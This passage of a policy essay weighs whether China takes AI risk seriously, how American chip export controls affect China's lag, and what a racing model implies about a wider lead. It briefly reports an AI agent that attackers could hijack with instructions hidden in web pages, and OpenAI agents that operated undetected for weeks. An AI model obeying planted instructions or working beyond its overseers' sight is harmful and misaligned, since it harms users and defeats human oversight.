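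The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) says that AI should always remain under human control, that countries should test AI systems according to their level of risk, and that major powers should be especially careful with military AI. It also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. The second phrase presumably refers to American export controls, which Washington tightened the month the initiative was published. Chinese diplomats who bring up chips at safety meetings, as the delegation in Geneva did, are therefore following a published position.

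A longer text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), followed at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. That point proposes a system for testing AI risks, sharing information about threats and preparing emergency responses, which is close to what many Western researchers want. Most of the other points concern spreading AI through data centres, shared data, industry and public services. In its *Special Edition*, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that works on AI safety and reports on it in English, called the safety proposals detailed but said it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

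China wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for AI governance, and it supports the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. Developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly, and Beijing has promised them help with AI since 2023. A central role for the UN would suit China even if its leaders had no fear of AI.

China has also moved ahead with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025 and which 29 countries joined as founding members in July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation. WAICO is based in Shanghai and aims to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Jamestown compares it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier, except that members mainly get access to Chinese models instead of loans. Beijing issued an action plan the same day covering eight areas, including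 data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). So far WAICO looks more like a development programme with diplomatic benefits than a safety regulator.

None of these proposals would slow AI development. In its 2025 plan, China encourages "bold experimentation", and neither Xi nor Trump has offered to slow down. This counts against Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion that Beijing wants a treaty to hold the Americans back while China catches up. A government with that aim should have shown some interest when American developers began calling for a slowdown, but Chinese state media attacked Amodei's proposal as a way to restrain China.

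### Chinese views of the talks

China's foreign ministry publicly supports AI dialogue with the United States. After the September summit, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Before the May summit, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

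Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected more specific comments from scholars around the time of that summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was "unrealistic" and preferred narrow exchanges on how to test models, along with joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add practical detail. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses to forbid.

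Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai accepted exchanges on incidents, testing methods and red-teaming, provided that the United States did not define the risks and then review Chinese technology against them, and that developing countries had a say. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's security ministry, argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It cited Mythos as a sign of how fast the technology was moving. Liu Chong of CICIR wants China and the United States to agree on a shared vocabulary of risk and a minimum framework.

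Other commentators see the talks as an American tactic. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no concessions on technology. According to Asia Times (2026), he told readers that Trump wanted a success before the midterm elections and would return to containing China afterward. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. Thorbecke thinks this is Beijing's main worry. In July, Xi called for AI to stay under human control but objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

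The sceptics can point to remarks by American officials such as Bessent, who said that the United States would build American values and ways of working into AI models and then spread them to other countries. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes this as a sign that the United States wants to set the world's norms.

The scholars show that influential people in China can describe the risks in detail and argue publicly for agreements about them. These scholars do not speak for the government, as Concordia AI notes. It is also hard to judge how common their views are, because foreigners hear most often from scholars who work with foreigners.

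### Safety research and domestic rules

Chinese research on the safety of frontier models has grown quickly. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months before May 2024. Thorbecke writes that the group's 2026 report found a rise of about 60% in monthly output between June 2025 and April 2026. Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks are part of this trend.

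This growth is weak evidence about state policy, because researchers choose topics for many reasons, including to get published and to make models more useful. The number of papers also doesn't show whether any of them ever led a developer to delay a model.

Official documents are closer to policy. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people, so the Chinese concern is less likely to have been expressed just for a foreign audience. However, they collected the documents in April 2024 and graded the overlap by their own judgement. Two governments can also name the same risk but give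 it very different priority.

Around the turn of 2026, a state-affiliated Chinese think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control, but called this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. China's official white paper on arms control discussed how AI might help with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but not how it might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

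The official position seems to have moved since then. Xi ended his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference by calling for better measures against loss of control, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). *AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2026) reports that by September, China's AI regulator had also raised loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. However, Mandarin generally uses one word for both "safety" and "security", and Webster cites Sheehan's observation that "control" means more in Xi's speech than preventing AI from going rogue. The speech covers the danger that Western researchers worry about, and probably the state's control over technology as well.

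Chinese agencies also react to particular products. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that attackers could trick with instructions hidden in web pages. The Ministry of State Security followed with a guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which soon had more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A later report from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, proposed eight new standards, mostly for AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks, but includes limits on how independently an agent may act.

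Binding rules are stronger evidence that Beijing takes AI risks seriously than research or standards are, because they cost companies money. The ban on AI partners for minors shows that Beijing will restrict a popular product. But the ban addresses a social harm inside China, and a government could care a great deal about that harm without worrying about runaway AI or bioweapons.

In February 2025 China also gained a body that could represent it in technical talks, the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it describes itself as China's counterpart to the American and British institutes that test AI. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, say that the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

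### What Chinese developers test

Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results alongside a model in the year before Concordia AI's 2026 report. The other five may have tested privately, so this is more direct evidence of poor transparency than of poor safety.

Tests of the models are more informative. The American and British testing institutes examined Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model from July 2026, and rated its hacking abilities well below those of the best American models. But they found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". The Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a low priority similarly tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

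Concordia AI runs its own tests of frontier models. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it said its risk scores had risen severalfold.

Some companies have become more careful. Zhipu, which had signed the international safety pledge for companies at the 2024 Seoul summit, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. ByteDance set up a safety department, and by late October Moonshot had taken steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks. Moonshot's steps cannot affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people downloaded after it published the weights in July.

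Singer sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him and supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but warns that the party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It also objects that the Chinese state considers some things safe that a freer society would consider dangerous.

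Weak safeguards at a private company do not prove that the government is indifferent to AI risks. But Beijing already makes the same companies enforce its rules on political content, so it could also make them test for dangerous abilities and publish the results. So far it seems to have preferred to encourage them. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, started a round of safety assessments in 2026 by inviting companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This difference suggests that Beijing currently prioritizes censorship over reducing extreme risks.

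### Why Beijing allows open release

Foreigners who doubt that China takes AI risks seriously probably most often cite its developers' release of capable open-weight models. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the dangers of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with powerful open-weight systems. The day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

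Open models bring China large benefits. They attract foreign users to Chinese technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes their low price and strong performance as a foundation of Beijing's bid to set AI rules. Open models also let Chinese agencies run them on their own computers, where no foreign company can switch them off.

Webster, a Stanford researcher, gives several reasons why officials might consider the danger tolerable for now. They are confident that surveillance would catch dissidents who used AI to organise. An attacker needs expertise and expensive hardware as well as a model. Chinese developers are also about six months behind American ones, so officials expect the Americans to encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next release. A senior engineer at Zhipu made a similar argument about hardware to the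 Jamestown Foundation. He said that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with its largest models, and that the United States has enough but already has better models.

These arguments are reasonable, but they are about China's own exposure. A hospital in Brazil with old software might be much easier to attack than a Chinese ministry. The plan to follow the Americans also depends on the Americans noticing a danger and telling others about it within six months. OpenAI's agents worked undetected for weeks in 2026, which used up a good part of that time. If Chinese developers catch up, the warning period disappears.

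Open release therefore shows that Beijing accepts more risk than many Western safety researchers would. Officials may still see dangers but expect the benefits to outweigh them.

### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October, three weeks after the Washington summit, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would restrict or prohibit exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent "non-state actors or malicious entities" from attacking infrastructure and government systems, and to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

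*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that the thresholds for AI models include two trillion parameters, a place among the world's top ten, and 10^26 operations of training compute. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the first. Companies could still sell access to their models through websites and apps. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but the ministries required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that the government is collecting information before deciding what to license.

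The draft rules exempt open-source technology that is already public and promise simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. This makes the safety explanation less convincing, because criminals could run open-weight models without supervision. As drafted, the rules seem better at keeping valuable private technology in China than at keeping dangerous models from criminals.

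ChinaTalk also notes that in recent years Beijing has used the list mainly for technologies that other countries depend on China for, such as rare-earth processing. The commerce ministry had earlier met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The Jamestown Foundation, citing Reuters, writes that officials at those meetings suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence. That sounds like an effort to protect an industry, but the draft also gives the government a legal way to stop a dangerous release, which it might use later. The draft also makes it harder to believe that Beijing objects to "unilateral coercive measures" on principle.

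### Diplomats, officers and requests for chips

Critics also point to how China negotiates. A former American official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing gave the Biden administration's first approaches "a cold shoulder", partly because of the export controls. It changed its mind when it realised that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to lead, and that talking had "little downside". On this account, Beijing agreed to talk for the sake of its reputation. It sent diplomats rather than scientists to Geneva, which fits that explanation, though the body that might now supply the scientists did not yet exist.

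By late 2025, the roles had partly reversed. When Xi met Trump that autumn, he spoke of good prospects for cooperation on AI, while the American side did not acknowledge discussing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Beijing's interest in talks was therefore not only a response to Mythos, which appeared the following spring.

Chinese military writers often describe arms control as a "struggle" in which each side tries to limit the other's strengths and protect its own. The officers who would have to carry out any pledge about military AI may therefore look for terms that hurt the American military more than theirs. But the Communist Party uses "struggle" routinely, and has applied it to campaigns against pollution and poverty. Officers who see a negotiation as a contest might also still want an agreement that left China no worse off. The word is a reason to expect hard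 bargaining over the terms, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing would sign.

China's persistent requests for chips are weaker evidence of its views on AI safety than either side tends to think, because a government that was short of chips and afraid of accidents would raise both. The Fudan analysis calls chips the most readily verifiable test of sincerity in the AI dialogue, which many Americans would take as proof that Beijing wants chips and cares little about safety. An article in Lawfare says that basically every AI researcher its authors met in China complained about a lack of computing power, and presumably some of those researchers also worry about safety.

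### Conduct that would separate fear from tactics

Beijing gives up almost nothing by making statements, so the most useful evidence would be a safety measure that requires it to sacrifice something. The first opportunity may come when a Chinese developer wants to publish a model that can build complete cyberattacks or give real help with a biological weapon. If the commerce ministry approves it automatically, the safety reasons for the October draft will look like a pretext. If it refuses, the government may be worried about misuse or may be protecting a valuable technology. Limits on who can use the model inside China would suggest that it is worried about misuse, because protecting the technology would give it no reason to impose them.

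Beijing could also require every leading developer to test for extreme risks and publish the results. This would take relatively few resources and no agreement with the United States. If half of the leading developers are still publishing nothing in a year or two, it will be harder to believe that Chinese leaders consider the danger urgent.

The incident channel offers a harder test of Beijing's motives. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its own agents, a prompt report would suggest that Beijing wants the channel for more than prestige, since a government that wanted only prestige would probably keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. A Chinese report about an American company's agents would prove little, because Beijing would readily make it.

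What Chinese delegates do after Washington refuses to discuss chips will help show what Beijing wants. If they return with people who test models and can answer technical questions, they probably want something from the safety talks themselves. If they cancel meetings or offer safety measures only in return for chips, McGuire is more likely to be right that Beijing cares far more about catching up than about safety. Xi's call for coordination in Shenzhen on the day the American chip rule took effect is weak evidence that Beijing takes the safety talks seriously. A technical meeting held despite the rule would be much stronger evidence.

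Beijing might pass these tests for cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists but fail them for loss of control, so Washington could find a serious partner on cyberattacks and still meet polite indifference on loss of control. The evidence of concern is strongest for cyberattacks, which China's ministries, scholars and security agencies all discuss and which could hurt China soon. It is weaker for loss of control, where the official statements are recent and the tests of models have been discouraging.

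## Whether export controls keep China behind and what a wider lead would do

McGuire's plan to put pressure on Beijing and the stricter case for denial both depend on American chip controls holding China back. Mallaby thinks the controls have failed. He and McGuire agree that Chinese developers are short of compute, so they disagree mainly about how much the shortage slows Chinese models and whether the benefits of a wider American lead would outweigh its drawbacks.

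### Four years of chip controls

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. McGuire told CFR's podcast that officials were betting that AI would improve as developers used more compute. Some officials were certain of this, while McGuire thought it likely and expected the controls to be worth having either way.

Chips were a good target because five firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan produce most of the advanced equipment used to make them. Every advanced chip also depends on some American technology, which gives Washington a legal claim over chips made in foreign factories. The first Trump administration used this claim against Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration later extended it to all of China.

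The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then spent two years closing gaps in the controls. The 2022 rule applied to chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so a designer could comply by slowing the connection. BIS changed the test a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new test measured a chip's computing power relative to its area. BIS also covered more chipmaking tools and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains.

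In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued its broadest export control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. They also repeatedly changed their policy on Nvidia's sales to China. In April they blocked the H20, a chip that complied with Biden's rules, and in July they allowed it again. In December they agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. McGuire calls the policy incoherent.

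The H200 decision became law in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such export licences with case-by-case review. The rule capped Nvidia's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half the number it shipped to US customers, and required Chinese buyers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

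### The H200s in Hong Kong

About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing will not approve large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing has let several large internet companies have about 10,000 each. It worries about depending on American technology, and it reportedly wants companies to use Chinese processors for running models and to keep any H200s for training. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s therefore does not necessarily mean that they did not want them.

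Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). In November, its interim chief executive announced that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, said that China had by then largely refused to accept deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

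American controls are therefore only one cause of China's chip shortage in 2026. The other is Beijing's fear of depending on Nvidia, which might be weaker if Washington had never cut off the supply. Chinese companies clearly want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

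### Smuggled and rented chips

Chip smuggling is hard to measure, but the case of Megaspeed shows how it might work. The Singapore-based company rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and possibly onward, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

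Until that month, however, Chinese developers had little need for smuggled chips. McGuire told Mallaby in 2026 that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government does not let China buy. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

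Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so the estimate is uncertain. But the remote-access trade seems much larger than the licensed one. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year.

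Washington may have left this route open on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that doing so let the American government see what Chinese companies were doing, protected American cloud companies' market share, and preserved leverage for later. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer at once, whereas a ban on selling chips takes years to have its full effect.

The rule of 16 November gives up some of those advantages. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750 H100s or H200s, the same limit counted in older chips. BIS now also requires licences for advanced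 chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

It is too early to see the rule's effect on Chinese models. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to The National Law Review, the limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work. A developer could therefore presumably rent smaller amounts from several unconnected owners, which would be adequate for running a model but impractical for training a large one.

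Data centres inside the United States may be a larger gap. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that selling chips to an American company in the United States is not an export, so BIS has few ways to stop that company from renting them out. The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House passed the bill in January.

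### What the gap estimates measure

Most estimates put China between three and eight months behind, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Estimate of China's lag | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months | McGuire, May 2026 | Overall capability, with no method given |
| Seven months | Epoch AI, cited to Congress in 2026 | An average since 2023, so it can hide a recent change |
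| Six or seven months | An analysis in ChinaTalk | The current lag, which it expects would double if Chinese developers could not follow American ones |
| Three to six months | Mallaby, on the CFR podcast | His own judgement of the best models |
| Five months | An American developer, September 2026 | Hacking ability only, for one Chinese model |
| Two years | DeepSeek's founder, May 2026 | A view he reportedly gave investors, based on China's share of compute |

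The hacking figure is for Zhipu's model and should not be applied to Chinese models in general, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models in the British and American tests. Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead, because companies withhold some of their strongest models from public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The two-year figure is about chips as much as models, and the chip gap is much wider. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's, and Huawei's own plans imply that Nvidia's will be 17 times as good in two years. China has much more computing power than it can produce. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), Epoch AI put the US share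 of the world's AI compute at about 70% and China's at about 15%. Imported chips presumably account for much of the difference between what China has and what it makes.

### Mallaby and McGuire on the results

Mallaby supported the export controls in January 2023 because he expected them to keep frontier AI from China and give the United States a big lead. He began to doubt them when DeepSeek released an impressive model at the start of 2025. He told The Wire China that the controls slow China "a bit" but don't stop it from getting powerful AI.

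Mallaby also thinks a lead of three to six months is worth less than people assumed. The head of a major AI laboratory once told him that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years, because by then AI would be improving itself and the race would be over. Mallaby finds this too simple, because putting AI to use takes time however good the model is. A law firm that wants to use AI on its clients' files, for example, has to get their consent, protect the data and change how its staff work. A country that adopts AI quickly could therefore make up for a slightly weaker model.

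McGuire replies that the controls never depended on self-improving AI. He expected them to have little effect at first and more as the best models needed more chips, so DeepSeek's success in 2025 did not surprise him. He thinks that unless the United States supplies compute to China, China might not have enough by 2027 or 2028 to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told Mallaby that a data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. McGuire agrees, but says Huawei cannot make enough chips to do this.

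Mallaby judges the controls by Chinese models and McGuire by Chinese chips, so both can be right about what they measure. To settle the argument, they would need to know how good Chinese models would be if China had been free to buy chips since 2022. They can't infer this from a steady seven-month gap, because the controls may have kept China from catching up, or China may have stayed behind for other reasons.

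McGuire is confident that without controls China would have built some of the world's largest data centres with state help. Mallaby accepts that China's rapid expansion of its electricity supply makes this plausible. Chinese companies regularly say that they lack compute, and the price of an H200 server in China supports their claim.

But Chinese companies are short of capital as well as compute, according to Chan. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), and Chinese companies might have struggled to match that even with unlimited access to Nvidia. The controls may also have helped China by giving developers a strong reason to do more with fewer chips and by providing Huawei with customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Luong credits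 open publication with helping Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier despite the chip shortage.

The controls have probably slowed China, since companies wouldn't pay triple for something that made no difference to them. But no one knows by how much. McGuire himself told Mallaby that it was "a little hard to say" where China would be without them.

### Could tighter rules add a year?

McGuire gives no calculation for his claim that tighter controls could widen the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. To estimate roughly what that would take, suppose the compute used for the best American model grows fourfold each year, and a Chinese developer can match an American model as soon as it has as much compute. A developer with a quarter of the Americans' compute would then be a year behind, and one with a sixteenth would be two years behind.

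By Epoch AI's figures, China had about a fifth of America's compute, which would put it about 14 months behind. The real gap is smaller, probably in part because following is easier than leading and because Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation.

On the same assumptions, widening the gap from eight months to 18 would require cutting China's compute, relative to America's, by about two thirds, and widening it to 24 months would require a cut of about five sixths. If remote access supplies a quarter of China's capacity, ending all of it would add only two or three months to the gap.

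So the November rule is very unlikely to produce McGuire's lead by itself. Washington would also have to stop smuggling, licensed sales and the supply of chipmaking tools, and then wait while American data centres grew faster than Chinese ones. This could happen in a few years if Huawei falls as far behind Nvidia as its own plans imply. Nvidia's backlog of orders would also help the Americans, because some of the chips China could not use would go to American developers.

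This calculation assumes that only compute matters. If Chinese developers keep getting better at using the compute they have, even a large cut in it might add less than a year to the lead.

### A race between two developers

A wider lead might make AI safer by giving the leader time to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*.

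In their model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's *enmity* toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

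Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and call the difference in skill the lead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − lead. That gives the follower a payoff of almost *s* − lead. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − enmity) × *s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when the first number is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than the lead divided by enmity. The leader can therefore be only this careful before the follower has a reason to cut corners and pass it:

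safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)

With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.4, and so does halving enmity to 0.5 while the lead stays at 0.2.

Controls might change both the lead and the enmity. If they doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would stay at 0.4. The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the follower's is what matters here because the follower decides whether to overtake, so Chinese anger about the controls is relevant. Mallaby says that Beijing could hardly avoid seeing them as an act of aggression. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, reported that in November China's foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion" and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.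 Nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and angry statements may not change how much risk a Chinese laboratory would take.

The model also measures a lead relative to the time a developer would save by skipping every precaution, rather than in months. If skipping them saved a year, an eight-month lead would be about 0.67, and an 18-month lead would be enough for full safety even at maximum enmity. If it saved three years, the same leads would be about 0.22 and 0.5. A wider lead would help in both cases, but if precautions took only six months, the United States would already have all the lead it needed.

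### Where the model may mislead

The model assumes that winning by a larger margin earns the leader nothing, so the leader uses its whole lead for safety. Real governments and companies do want a larger margin. For instance, a company that is further ahead can charge more for its models. If the leader keeps part of its lead for such reasons, a wider lead leaves AI less safe than the formula predicts.

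The leading American developer's closest rival is also usually another American developer, and controls on China do not widen the gap between them. American companies presumably dislike each other's success less than Washington and Beijing do, but in the formula a rival two months behind with enmity of 0.25 limits the leader exactly as much as one eight months behind with enmity of 1. Pushing China back to 18 months would then leave the leader just as hurried, because the American rival would still be two months behind.

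Having more teams also increases the danger, according to *Racing to the precipice*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes are presumably too far behind to affect the leader now.

More surprisingly, teams in the model can create more danger by knowing more about each other's capability. Two teams that know they are equally capable will cut their precautions almost to nothing. This is a problem for advocates of engagement who hope that information will calm the race, though the result applies only to information about how close each team is to winning. The model does not cover telling a rival how to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour.

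### When the follower's mistakes also matter

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a follower that loses the race does no harm, however careless it was. That might be right if the first very powerful AI determines the whole outcome, but it is wrong for a follower that publishes an open-weight model that criminals can use to attack banks.

More recent research suggests that followers may become careless because they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A mathematical model using a few simple strategies, such as copying the opponent, could reproduce the pattern. The players were not governments or laboratories,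 so the experiment is only weak evidence about how Beijing would behave. But it suggests that a wider lead could make the leader more careful and the follower less so.

Which of these effects matters more depends on the risk. If the main danger is that the world's most advanced model escapes control, American caution matters most and a wider lead could help. The follower's safeguards matter just as much if the main danger is misuse of models that are a few months old. A wider lead would at least delay the follower's dangerous models, giving banks and hospitals more time to fix their software.

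Uncertainty also weakens the result for two teams. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model that combines the fears of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. In such a race, a lead improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee a win. A follower might therefore keep racing even when far behind, and a leader might never feel secure enough to slow down.

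### Would a wider lead bring Beijing to the table?

McGuire expects Chinese leaders to accept limits once they see a wide and growing gap. The Cold War doesn't clearly support this. Washington and Moscow signed the 1963 test ban when the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, but they agreed to limit their missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

Parity might make it easier for the United States and China to agree on limits to AI capability. If the United States were two years ahead, a shared cap on model size would stop it while China caught up. A shared cap on the rate of progress would instead keep China two years behind for as long as it complied. The Americans would strongly object to the first deal and the Chinese to the second. When the two countries are level, the two limits have nearly the same effect, and neither side gives up a lead or accepts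 a permanent disadvantage. The size of the gap matters much less for an agreement to test models or report accidents, because such an agreement does not fix either country's position.

McGuire could answer that a country close to parity has no reason to stop, because it expects to win. That may be true, but then Beijing's expectations matter more than the current gap. A government should negotiate soon if it thinks it will keep falling behind, before its position gets worse, and wait if it expects to catch up.

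The chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing is prepared to wait. If Chinese leaders were alarmed about losing ground this year, they could let in 600,000 chips that their own companies want. They seem to prefer slower progress now to dependence on an American supplier. More pressure might change their minds or convince them that they were right to stop relying on American chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that racing would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

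Beijing's refusal of H200s is also a problem for Mallaby, who would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety agreement. Washington cannot get much in return for chips that Beijing turns away. China might still make concessions for Blackwell chips or for chipmaking tools, which would help it become independent, but American supporters of the controls would least like to sell those.

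## Whether cooperation on safety gives away technology

Washington can block chip sales to China, but people can share know-how in conversation. Bessent expects American and Chinese officials to exchange best practices for testing models, so critics reasonably ask whether explaining how to make AI safer would also help a rival make it more capable.

### Why safety methods can help a rival

Training on human feedback makes a model more useful as well as safer, and RAND points out that a developer can use this training to promote either American values or Communist Party ideology.

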